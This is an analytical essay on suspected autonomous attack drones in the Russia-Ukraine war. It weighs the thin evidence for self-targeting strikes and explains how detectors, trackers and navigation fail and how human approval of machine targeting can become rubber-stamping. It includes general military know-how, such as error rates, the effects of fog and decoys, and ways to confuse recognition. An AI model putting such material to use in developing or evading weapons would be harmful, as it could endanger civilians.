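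But the same crew had sent an explosive charge at a petrol station in a large city. Local air defence officials say that Russia had been aiming these drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, and also at military recruitment centres. Kramer adds that it is unclear why Russia picked such targets for its trials. Anyone who tries to blow up propane tanks at a petrol station should expect to kill whoever is standing nearby. Had the drone worked as designed, it might have killed more people than it did. The failure changed who died and where, and possibly how many, in an attack likely to kill civilians anyway. Most of the responsibility for the danger belongs to the choice of the petrol station, which was a human choice on every account except the OECD's. (Whether that choice was a crime is a legal question with its own tests.)

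It isn't clear that target selection by software contributed to the deaths. A drone with no recognition software, flying to fixed coordinates, could have hit the same block of flats. If the software had already locked onto a tank and was steering the drone straight at it, with the building in the way, its selection contributed. The reports don't cover what the computer was doing in the last seconds or why the drone failed to get round the building.

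A pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the building. The pilot might then have steered around it and hit the petrol station as ordered, or seen people and turned away. Human control would have removed the navigational error, but it would have protected the people at the station only if the pilot was willing to spare them.

The city has since tried to confuse the recognition software. Tom's Hardware reports that people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, and that the defences now include some 240 miles (about 390 km) of anti-drone netting. It is not known what a Molniya does if it reaches a petrol station and doesn't recognise a propane tank. It might revert to its programmed coordinates or hit something else that resembles a tank.

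### The V2U

Russia's other suspected self-targeting drone, the V2U, is also a fixed-wing aircraft, and the Ukrainian evidence about it is older. Tom's Hardware dates its combat use to February 2025 and describes a Ukrainian teardown that found a Jetson Orin on a Chinese circuit board. Bondar used that kind of technical analysis, along with reports of the drones' behaviour, to conclude that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone. V2Us had flown where jamming should have stopped them, had appeared to select targets independently, and had flown in groups that seemed to coordinate using visual markings.

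Evidence of how a drone behaved in flight is valuable because a list of its parts shows only what it could have done. But an observer on the ground who sees a drone turn towards a lorry can't tell why it turned. Its crew might have chosen that lorry and loaded a picture of it before launch.

Reports about the V2U's parts also seem to conflict. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists an Intel wireless adapter among the drone's components, while Bondar reports that the intercepted aircraft lacked the communication parts an operator would need. Both can be true, because such adapters usually work over short distances and a crew could use one to load maps before take-off. But a reader who saw only the word "wireless" in a parts list could easily conclude that the drone had a link to its operator.

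Ukrainian air defence experts told the Times that some V2U trials covered only the last stretch of the flight, after a human had chosen the target. Aircraft of the same model may therefore have flown with different software or instructions, so a finding about one wreck may not apply to another.

Bondar also wrote in her April 2026 report that Russia kept using the system "despite resulting civilian casualties". That was three months before the strike that she later called the first documented case of civilian deaths. The earlier casualties may all have been wounded people, or there may have been earlier deaths that nobody could tie to an autonomous flight.

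### Ukraine's "Terminator" test

In June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had killed Russian soldiers with fully autonomous drones about two years earlier. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. He spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy in London had arranged.

According to Kokhanovskyy, a military unit launched ten quadcopters towards the front. They flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces his description, in which the crew had "no connection to the drone at all" and got no pictures back. He said the drones would kill whatever they found in the area.

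Nobody could watch the test, so the unit sent piloted drones afterwards to look. It found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian account, adds that the Ukrainians credited the autonomous drones with the deaths because the scene closely resembled those that ordinary Ukrainian drones leave behind. The resemblance suggests that a drone killed the soldiers, but it could have been a piloted one, since piloted Ukrainian drones were hunting soldiers along the same front. To attribute the deaths to the test, the unit would have needed footage of the area just before the launch and a record of every other attack there between the launch and the inspection. As 24 Канал notes, nobody has published video or any other direct proof of what the autonomous drones did.

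The result also falls well short of "everything". If each target took one drone, then roughly seven of the ten hit nothing that anyone found. The crew had no way to know whether those seven crashed in a field, dived at a burnt-out vehicle or struck someone whom the piloted drones missed.

Retellings of the test disagree on basic facts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates it to 2024, which fits "two years ago". Lrytas, a Lithuanian outlet that translated most of the article, places it near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during Ukraine's counteroffensive, but the large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023. The two accounts would agree if Lrytas meant a local counterattack in 2024. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* calls the drones Kokhanovskyy's own aircraft, while *Potrjeno* reports that he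 insisted they were not Aero Center's. According to Lrytas, he supplied the technology before Aero Center existed, which probably explains the confusion. *Potrjeno* also says the drones flew without cameras, which seems inconsistent with software that searches for targets. They more likely had cameras but transmitted no pictures.

Kokhanovskyy, the only public source, was not present at the test and has the story second-hand. He also has a commercial interest, since Aero Center is developing a battery of 64 interceptor drones that two people could run, and he wants Ukraine to drop its requirement that a human check the target at the end of an interception. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, calls the story the clearest public account yet of such killings, "if accurate", which is a fair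 assessment. A Ukrainian unit plausibly tried this once. It is a reasonable guess that the drones killed the soldiers found afterwards, but the people who made that guess could not see the attack.

If the description is accurate, the unit confined the drones to an area but set almost no other limit on what they could attack. The drones would have treated a wounded soldier, a medic or a villager who had stayed behind the same as an armed infantryman. The unit may have thought it unlikely that any such person was there, but it had no way to find out once the drones had left.

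### The tests in Crimea

In July 2026, shortly after losing his post as Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Antena 3, he said the drones had aimed at fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

The tests probably happened, because a former minister describing his own government's conduct is a far better placed source than a drone maker who was not there. The claim about civilians is harder to accept at face value. Fedorov spoke for the side that launched the drones, the depots were in territory that Russia controls, and workers at a fuel depot may well be civilians. Meduza says more cautiously that no deaths from these attacks have been reported so far.

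His account is also hard to reconcile with what Ukrainian defence companies told New Scientist in June, which was that the authorities forbade AI in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment, said at the time that his troops did not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. The difference would make sense if tests were exempt from the rule or if units applied it unevenly. In either case, a published rule that a human must confirm each strike is poor evidence that a human confirmed any particular strike.

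### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, was for years the standard example of a drone that hunted people on its own. The example comes from a 2021 report by the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. The report suggested that Libya's Government of National Accord had used such drones in 2020 against retreating forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander fighting it. Campaigners still quote the report's description of a "fire, forget and find" capability.

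The Libyan case is the weakest of the four. Lrytas reports that the panel gave no details about its source for these claims and did not say whether the drones had injured or killed anybody. A Kargu-2 that can search for its own target can also fly under a pilot's control, so finding one in Libya would not show how it had flown. The report documents neither a death nor an autonomous strike, yet many retellings presented the passage as an account of the first killing by an autonomous drone.

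### What would settle the question

Investigators who want to know whether the drone in a strike chose its target first have to show that the computer they are examining came from that drone. They need photographs of the computer where it fell, its serial number, and a copy of its memory made before anyone else handled it.

They then need the mission file, which holds the instructions the crew loaded before launch. A picture of one particular building or an exact coordinate for the final dive would suggest that a person chose the target, while a list of object types and a search boundary would suggest that the software did. The program itself also matters, because independent engineers could run it on video of the same approach and see what it selects.

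None of this shows what happened on the flight in question. For that, investigators need a timestamped log showing when the last command arrived, if any did, when the software first recognised something, what score it assigned, which object it selected, and when the drone began its dive. Saved camera frames would show what else was in view. In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could tell from a dozen lines of such a log whether the software had chosen a propane tank before the drone hit the wall.

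Such records are rare, partly for reasons that will persist. The warhead is close to the computer, so drones that kill people tend to destroy the evidence, and those that survive for inspection are usually duds that killed nobody. Beskrestnov noted that the intercepted Molniya also had a separate detonation circuit, which destroys the drone if someone opens the top cover. A drone without a link also can't transmit its log. The side that launched it still has the mission file and perhaps film from a reconnaissance drone, but it has little reason to publish them, especially if the drone killed the wrong people.

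## How does a drone come to hit the wrong thing?

Investigators have so few flight logs that they can seldom say why a particular drone, such as the one in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wrong thing. Engineers know more about how the software can fail in general, because they test it on video in which people have already marked the right answers. Armies seldom publish tests of the software they use, so most public test results come from academic or off-the-shelf software.

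### From image to score

The onboard computer receives each camera frame as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. An object detector is a neural network, a program that engineers tune on example images in which people have boxed and named objects. It passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to larger shapes. The detector then produces candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for every class in the training images, such as "tank" or "truck". The program merges boxes that overlap heavily, keeps the best-scoring class for each, and drops every box whose score falls below a threshold.

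A detector gives an object that belongs to none of its classes either no box or the label of whatever it most resembles. According to CSIS, the target types for one Ukrainian kit, made by ZIR System, include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The list has no separate entry for combine harvesters, so the detector would have to ignore one or label it as something else.

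The score measures how strongly the box resembles the training examples, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine in ten such boxes are right. The share that are right depends on how closely the scene matches the training images, and a network can give a high score to something quite unlike them.

Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer civilian vehicles and miss more military ones, and lowering it does the reverse. No setting avoids both errors unless every military vehicle scores higher than every civilian one. The army or its supplier sets the threshold, but the two errors harm different people. The army loses an opportunity when the detector misses a tank, while a false detection may lead the army to kill a family.

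### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Suppose a detector finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In an area with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so about half of its detections are wrong. In an area with 200 military and 800 civilian vehicles, the same detector flags 190 military vehicles and 16 civilian ones, so only about one detection in 13 is wrong.

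| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 800 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 980 | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| 2 | 998 | about 2 | about 20 | 91% |

The same detector produces all three rows. A commander who knows the 95% and the 2% still has to estimate civilian traffic to work out how many strikes will go wrong. In the area with 20 military vehicles, a drone that meets vehicles in random order and dives at the first object above its threshold is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one.

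With a stricter threshold, the detector might find only 80% of military vehicles and flag only 0.5% of civilian ones. In that area, it would flag 16 military and about 5 civilian vehicles, and the share of its detections that were wrong would fall from half to under a quarter. The army would miss four military vehicles instead of one.

The military vehicles may also have left before the drone arrives, in which case every detection is wrong. If errors are independent, a drone that keeps searching until something scores high enough has a roughly even chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle as a target by the time it has passed 35. Requiring several consecutive frames to agree would lower the error rate, but by less than one might expect, because those frames show the same vehicle from nearly the same angle.

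All of this applies mainly to drones that select their own targets, since with terminal guidance a person picks the vehicle.

### Conditions unlike the training images

The 95% and 2% in the example would come from a test, and they hold only where conditions resemble that test. They depend heavily on how large the target appears in the image. With a camera 640 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, the picture spans about 580 m at a distance of 500 m, so a tank 7 m long covers about 8 pixels. It reaches 32 pixels only at about 120 m, which is six seconds before impact at 20 m/s. With three times as many pixels across, the sensor would reach that size at about 360 m, and a zoom lens would reach it from even farther away. Systems that lock on at 1 km presumably have better cameras than this one, or else they lock on to a target only a handful of pixels long.

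Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of public detectors on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks, some partly hidden by trees or rain. A European defence project had recorded the footage and kept it private, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. The researchers measured average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts only if the box drawn around the object overlaps the correct box closely enough. The best score on aerial footage was 27.1%. On a stricter version of the measure, which requires closer overlap, no detector scored above 10% for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air.

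Some of the reasons for these low scores would hardly matter in a real drone attack. The researchers had not trained the detectors on military footage, and some boxes lost marks for leaving out a tank's gun barrel. But in one way the test was easier than a real attack, because it merged tanks, army trucks and family cars into one class, "vehicle", so a detector could have scored 100% without telling a tank from a bus.

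When the team trained one detector further on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities, its score on views from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on views from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%.

Performance can vary just as much within one war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a single classifier on 289 vehicle images cut from three videos from Ukraine. People had already drawn boxes around the vehicles, so the classifier only had to sort them into types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It got 81% right on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The classifier was a general-purpose model that hadn't been trained for the task, and three videos are very few, so the percentages mean little for military systems. The spread is more worrying, because a crew can't be sure before launch which video its own flight will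 resemble.

Bad weather can cause both kinds of error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested a detector in ten densities of artificial fog and found that its average precision fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog. Most of the loss came in light to moderate fog, so the detector could already be unreliable in weather that a crew considered only slightly hazy. Training on foggy images helped at every density but did not prevent the collapse in the thickest fog. The detector was looking up from the ground for drones, a different task from looking down for vehicles, and it failed mainly by missing things. A drone that fails to detect its target in fog might do no harm. But *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) found that when a drone looks down, dense fog can blur objects and background together and cause false detections.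 An army that lowered the detection threshold to compensate for fog would get more false detections.

A detector trained on aerial images of one area can also lose accuracy in another. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to changes in road layout, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle. Its method for adapting a detector to a new area improved average precision by 4–23% over training on the old area alone, which gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a detector can lose when it is moved.

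It is hard to say how much training material would be enough. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames, which they calculate would fill less than ten hours of film. Running time is a crude measure, as they partly concede, because developers may have chosen the frames carefully. Photographs from hundreds of places would be far more useful than a similar number of frames filmed over one test range.

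Better training would not remove every mistake, because whether a vehicle can lawfully be attacked depends on what it is doing, and a picture shows only what it looks like. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, even if people are stripping it for scrap. A farmer may drive an old army lorry, and soldiers often ride in ordinary pickups. ZIR's software recognises civilian cars, though CSIS doesn't say whether crews use that class to find targets or to rule them out. If they use it to find targets, the detector can't tell a soldier's car from a nurse's.

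Both armies also put out decoys such as inflatable tanks and dummy artillery. CSIS says AI software can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for the same kind of software. It gives no measured rate for either claim. A strike on a decoy in an empty field wastes only the drone, but a decoy beside a house draws the strike to the house. Engineers respond by retraining their models often, and each new version may have different error rates from the last one tested.

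### When the tracker follows something else

Even after the operator or detector has marked the right target, the tracker can switch to a similar object nearby, such as the next truck in a convoy. Researchers call such an object a distractor.

*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) shows how a tracking error can become permanent in SAM2, a program that follows objects through video. SAM2 stores the first frame, in which a person marked the target, and the six most recent frames, which cover a fifth of a second at the usual 30 frames per second. It stores new frames even while the target is out of sight, so after the target passes briefly behind a tree, the first frame may be the only stored one that shows it. If SAM2 then starts following the wrong truck, its recent frames soon show only that truck.

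They also found that, just before SAM2 failed, one of its alternative answers had often picked out the distractor. They used this disagreement between answers to decide which frames to store for longer, and the change improved a faster tracker by up to 11%. A drone could perhaps break off an attack when its tracker's answers disagree in this way, though the researchers did not test that. Attack drones may well run simpler trackers than SAM2 because their computers are cheap.

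Military vehicles are hard to track because those of the same type often look nearly identical from above. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) tested a tracker on 119 drone videos with 18,421 frames in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*, a paper partly from Ukraine's defence ministry. Their best training method still produced 471 identity switches, in which the tracker gives one vehicle's identity to another, or about one every 39 frames across all the vehicles in view. The tracker also struggled once a vehicle had been out of view for more than a couple of seconds. These were surveillance videos processed at around five frames per second, so vehicles moved a long way between frames. A drone in its final approach normally follows one object at a higher frame rate and should switch identities less often.

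An attacking drone moves violently. In *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 trackers on footage of streets, campuses and industrial sites, filmed from a drone that turned, climbed and swooped. They counted identity switches, where a tracker confuses one object with another or labels the same object as a new one. The counts ranged from 256 to 6,452, and because all the trackers used the same detector, this 25-fold difference came from the tracking method. The best tracker scored 74.8% on a measure of how consistently it kept each object's identity. The team left out extreme weather for flight safety, and nobody was jamming the drone or hiding from it.

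A lock on the wrong object may also look correct. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026) reports that, in tests of drones tracking other drones, look-alikes sometimes led to "incorrect but visually plausible localization". The box surrounds an object of the right kind, so an operator who glances at the screen sees nothing wrong. This error is harder to notice than that of the Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris in 2024.

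### How a drone loses its position

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate where it is by starting from its last known position and adding up its movements since then. The errors add up as well. If an accelerometer, the sensor that measures changes in speed, has a constant error b, the resulting position error after time t is:

error = ½ × b × t²

A constant accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the drone's estimated position off by 18 m after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. A constant heading error of one degree puts the drone about 1.7 km to one side of its course after 100 km and about 17 km after 1,000 km. Comparing camera images of the ground with stored images can correct the drift, but open water, fresh snow and fog leave few visible features to compare.

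Drift may not matter much over short distances. CSIS describes a common Ukrainian targeting kit, the VGI-9, whose cruise mode holds altitude, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed zone. Over a few hundred metres the drone drifts little, and a pilot who regains the link can correct its course.

The best-documented cases of drones coming down in the wrong place involve long flights. On 25 March 2026 a Ukrainian drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt, and that other drones came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. In May another drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne. According to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes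 inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, the incident set off a political crisis that ended with the Latvian prime minister's resignation.

Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that 39 drones had entered by December, on 12 different days, and that six of the drones fell on Estonian territory. Estonia's defence minister noted that Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in that time, so probably no more than one or two percent of them strayed into Estonia.

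Electronic warfare is a likely cause, but the evidence differs from case to case. The Estonian military said that Russia was jamming and spoofing heavily when a NATO jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May (Global News, *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace*, 2026). The minister's list of possible causes in December also included mistakes in setting the route and damage from air defences. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace one night in November (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). One of them crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, which has no confirmed explanation for it.

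Ukraine says Russia redirects the drones on purpose, which Russia could do by spoofing. But jamming and spoofing meant only to protect the ports would also send drones astray, and Military Times found it unclear which was happening. None of these accounts suggests that software picked the chimney or the oil site as a target. These incidents were navigation failures, and a drone with no recognition software could have ended up in the same places.

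A position error is more dangerous in a drone that selects its own targets. Suppose the crew chose an area near the front with 200 military and 800 civilian vehicles, but drift or spoofing carries the drone to a town with 2 military and 998 civilian vehicles. The drone still searches for vehicles there. Of the vehicles it identifies as military, the share that are civilian rises from 8% to 91%, even though the detector works as before.

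### People who arrive after lock-on

The drone can also hit the vehicle the operator marked and kill someone who has arrived since. A person walking up to the vehicle changes only a few pixels at the edge of the tracker's box, so the drone continues its attack unless its designers have also kept a detector running and written a rule for calling off the strike.

How often this happens depends on the place and the length of the approach. If someone comes to a parked vehicle every five minutes on average, and stays, the chance of a new arrival is about 8% during a 25-second approach and 28% during a 100-second one. The chance would be much higher near a shop or a well. Precision also matters, since a hit anywhere within the "reasonable radius" that operators accept may disable a tank but could also injure or kill a person standing beside it.

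### Surrender, wounds and medical status

A detector can learn to recognize trucks from a few thousand pictures because they share a shape. Surrendering soldiers give it no common shape to learn. One raises his hands, another waves a shirt, and a third drops his rifle and lies face down. They are all protected because they have shown an intention to stop fighting, which an observer has to infer from what they do over time and in context. A single frame of a man lying still in a field can look the same whether he is wounded, dead, asleep, hiding or taking aim.

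Medical status is even harder to recognize because it depends on a person's assigned duties. A medic may wear the same uniform as the soldier beside him, distinguished only by an armband. In an image from the 640-pixel camera described earlier, a red cross 10 cm wide would span about half a pixel at 100 m, and training cannot recover detail that the sensor didn't record. Mud or a turned shoulder can hide even a larger emblem.

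The ZIR kit's published list of classes includes "infantry" but has no entry for surrendering, wounded or medical personnel. A test of the detector would therefore count "infantry" as the correct label for a wounded rifleman. Soldiers trying to surrender may also encounter only drones. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he had seen only drones on the battlefield until he gave himself up.

Designers could program a drone to break off an attack when it detects partial signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white cloth. This rule would miss many people who deserve protection, but if it spared a legitimate target by mistake, the army would lose the target and nobody would die. One objection is that enemy soldiers would learn to raise their hands whenever they heard a drone and then pick up their rifles again. A pilot can circle and watch what they do next, but a one-way drone with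 a few minutes of battery left, no link and no instructions for this situation can only strike or give up the attack.

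## When the link holds, does the operator really decide?

An operator connected to a drone by fibre-optic cable, or by a radio link that survives jamming, can call off a strike until a few seconds before impact. This protects people only if the operator would notice a reason to call it off. An operator who approves every target the software marks doesn't change what the drones hit, even though the army can truthfully say that a human approved each strike.

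### Too little time

Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, and each needs 20 seconds of attention every two minutes so that the operator can look at what the software has marked and accept or reject it. Ten drones would then need 200 seconds of attention every 120 seconds. One operator can supervise at most six, and even then has no time to look twice at anything.

Even six is optimistic, because it assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. Each drone needs the operator for a sixth of the time. If requests come at random moments, the chance that at least one of the other five drones already needs attention when a new request arrives is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. The new request may then wait 20 seconds or more, and a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 400 m in 20 seconds. With three drones, the chance of such an overlap is about 31%.

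An operator with ten drones can still keep up by giving each request 12 seconds instead of 20. A log of approvals would look the same unless it also recorded how long the operator looked at each request.

The same pressure affects the people who check targets at headquarters. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on Ukraine, describes Avengers, a Ukrainian program that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. The article warns that exhausted analysts may end up "rubber-stamping" its output, but that risk depends heavily on how many analysts there are. Checking 12,000 targets at one minute each takes 200 hours a week, which five people could manage, while ten minutes each would require about fifty people. The article gives neither the number of analysts nor the share of targets they reject,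 so its warning is plausible but unproven.

Armies buy this software partly to save staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the output was comparable, each person handled about a hundred times as much. Much of the saving presumably came from searching and passing messages, which raise little concern when a computer does them, but some of those 2,000 people would also have been able to spot mistakes.

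Fatigue makes all this worse. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian frontline units operate at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. The remaining operators probably work longer shifts, alongside replacements who have seen fewer targets.

### Too little in the picture

A drone's camera shows less of the surroundings as it gets closer. With the 60-degree lens from the earlier example, the picture is 115 m wide at a distance of 100 m and 58 m wide at 50 m. From far away, the operator can see the whole street but can't make out who is in it. By the time a person is large enough to recognise, the school gate 60 m to one side has left the frame. At 20 m/s, the drone covers the last 100 m in five seconds, and the video delay takes up about half of that time.

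An operator who looks after several drones, and switches to this one only when the software prompts for a decision, lacks even the memory of the street that a pilot would have from flying the drone since take-off.

### Do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It produces two kinds of error. An operator might approve a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank, or might fail to notice the people beside a real tank because the software drew no box around them. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

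*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on this question. The experimenters asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Participants answered first, and in most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer and they could switch. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

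Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI and had used it. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated this rate at 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little. If that is right, a one-hour introduction to AI could leave an operator more trusting than one with no training.

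But switching isn't the same as automation bias, because the advice was often right. The participants also had good reason to listen to an adviser. During practice, with no time limit and a clear view, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on machines than about how often a competent operator defers to one.

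In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had averaged 77% in practice. They were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

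Those percentages make both groups look more careful than they were, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets made these errors even though they were trained, rested volunteers who could see the evidence.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials with AI advice, whether or not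 the AI agreed, and the analysis has 516.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more knowledge of AI and more military training than the public, but neither was randomly assigned. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and more of the cadets were men. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for sex, age, practice scores and AI background, so training is a reasonable guess.

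Experiments on civilians give another reason to expect less automation bias from professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. The other four all tested experts on work that fitted their jobs, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it.

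Drone operators are experts with a stake in the result, so the online studies probably exaggerate their bias. But participants in both aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they received the AI's answer. An operator whose screen already shows a red box labelled "tank" never forms that independent first opinion. Nobody in these experiments was tired, under fire or watching several screens.

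### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them to the crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate.

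The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known of it as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he had to make his final decision within a minute. During that time he was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell around the control room.

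Rogers knew that the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, was heading towards him and had not answered radio warnings. His crew told him it was an F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed. In fact it was an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet.

The F-14 label came from a crew member's transponder reader, which picks up the identification codes aircraft send out. He had left it pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed the airliner was an F-14, some of them seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit that belief. The Navy's medical advisers called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought fatigue and stress had contributed.

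The crew had several chances to catch the mistake. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it, partly because of the darkness in the control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers's adviser on air threats had a screen that showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the reports of a descent without checking the screen. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people making the reports. The large display Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

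On the Vincennes, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code, but the people advising the captain relied on each other's word instead. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official record doesn't support that reading. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

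The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who had ordered the inquiry, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, since a plane at the true altitude could also have attacked. The American military was judging its own officers, and Crowe's view is more favorable to them. The investigators' opinion was closer to Crist's. They thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's system.

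Rogers had the authority to refuse a recommendation and had already used it. His adviser had wanted to engage at 20 miles, and Rogers held off because the ship's sensors had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. But his crew gave him the wrong facts, and he had under a minute to discover the error.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system trusted incorrect computer output. On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*). A Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F-18. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted three aircrew killed in the two incidents.

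The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like theirs. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister summarising the Royal Air Force's inquiry for Parliament, told MPs that the battery had misidentified the jet while following its rules for self-defence. The failure of the Tornado's identification transponder contributed. The crew saw a track that looked like a missile coming for them and received no signal that it was friendly. They also had little chance of getting a second opinion, since the inquiry found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters in some cases.

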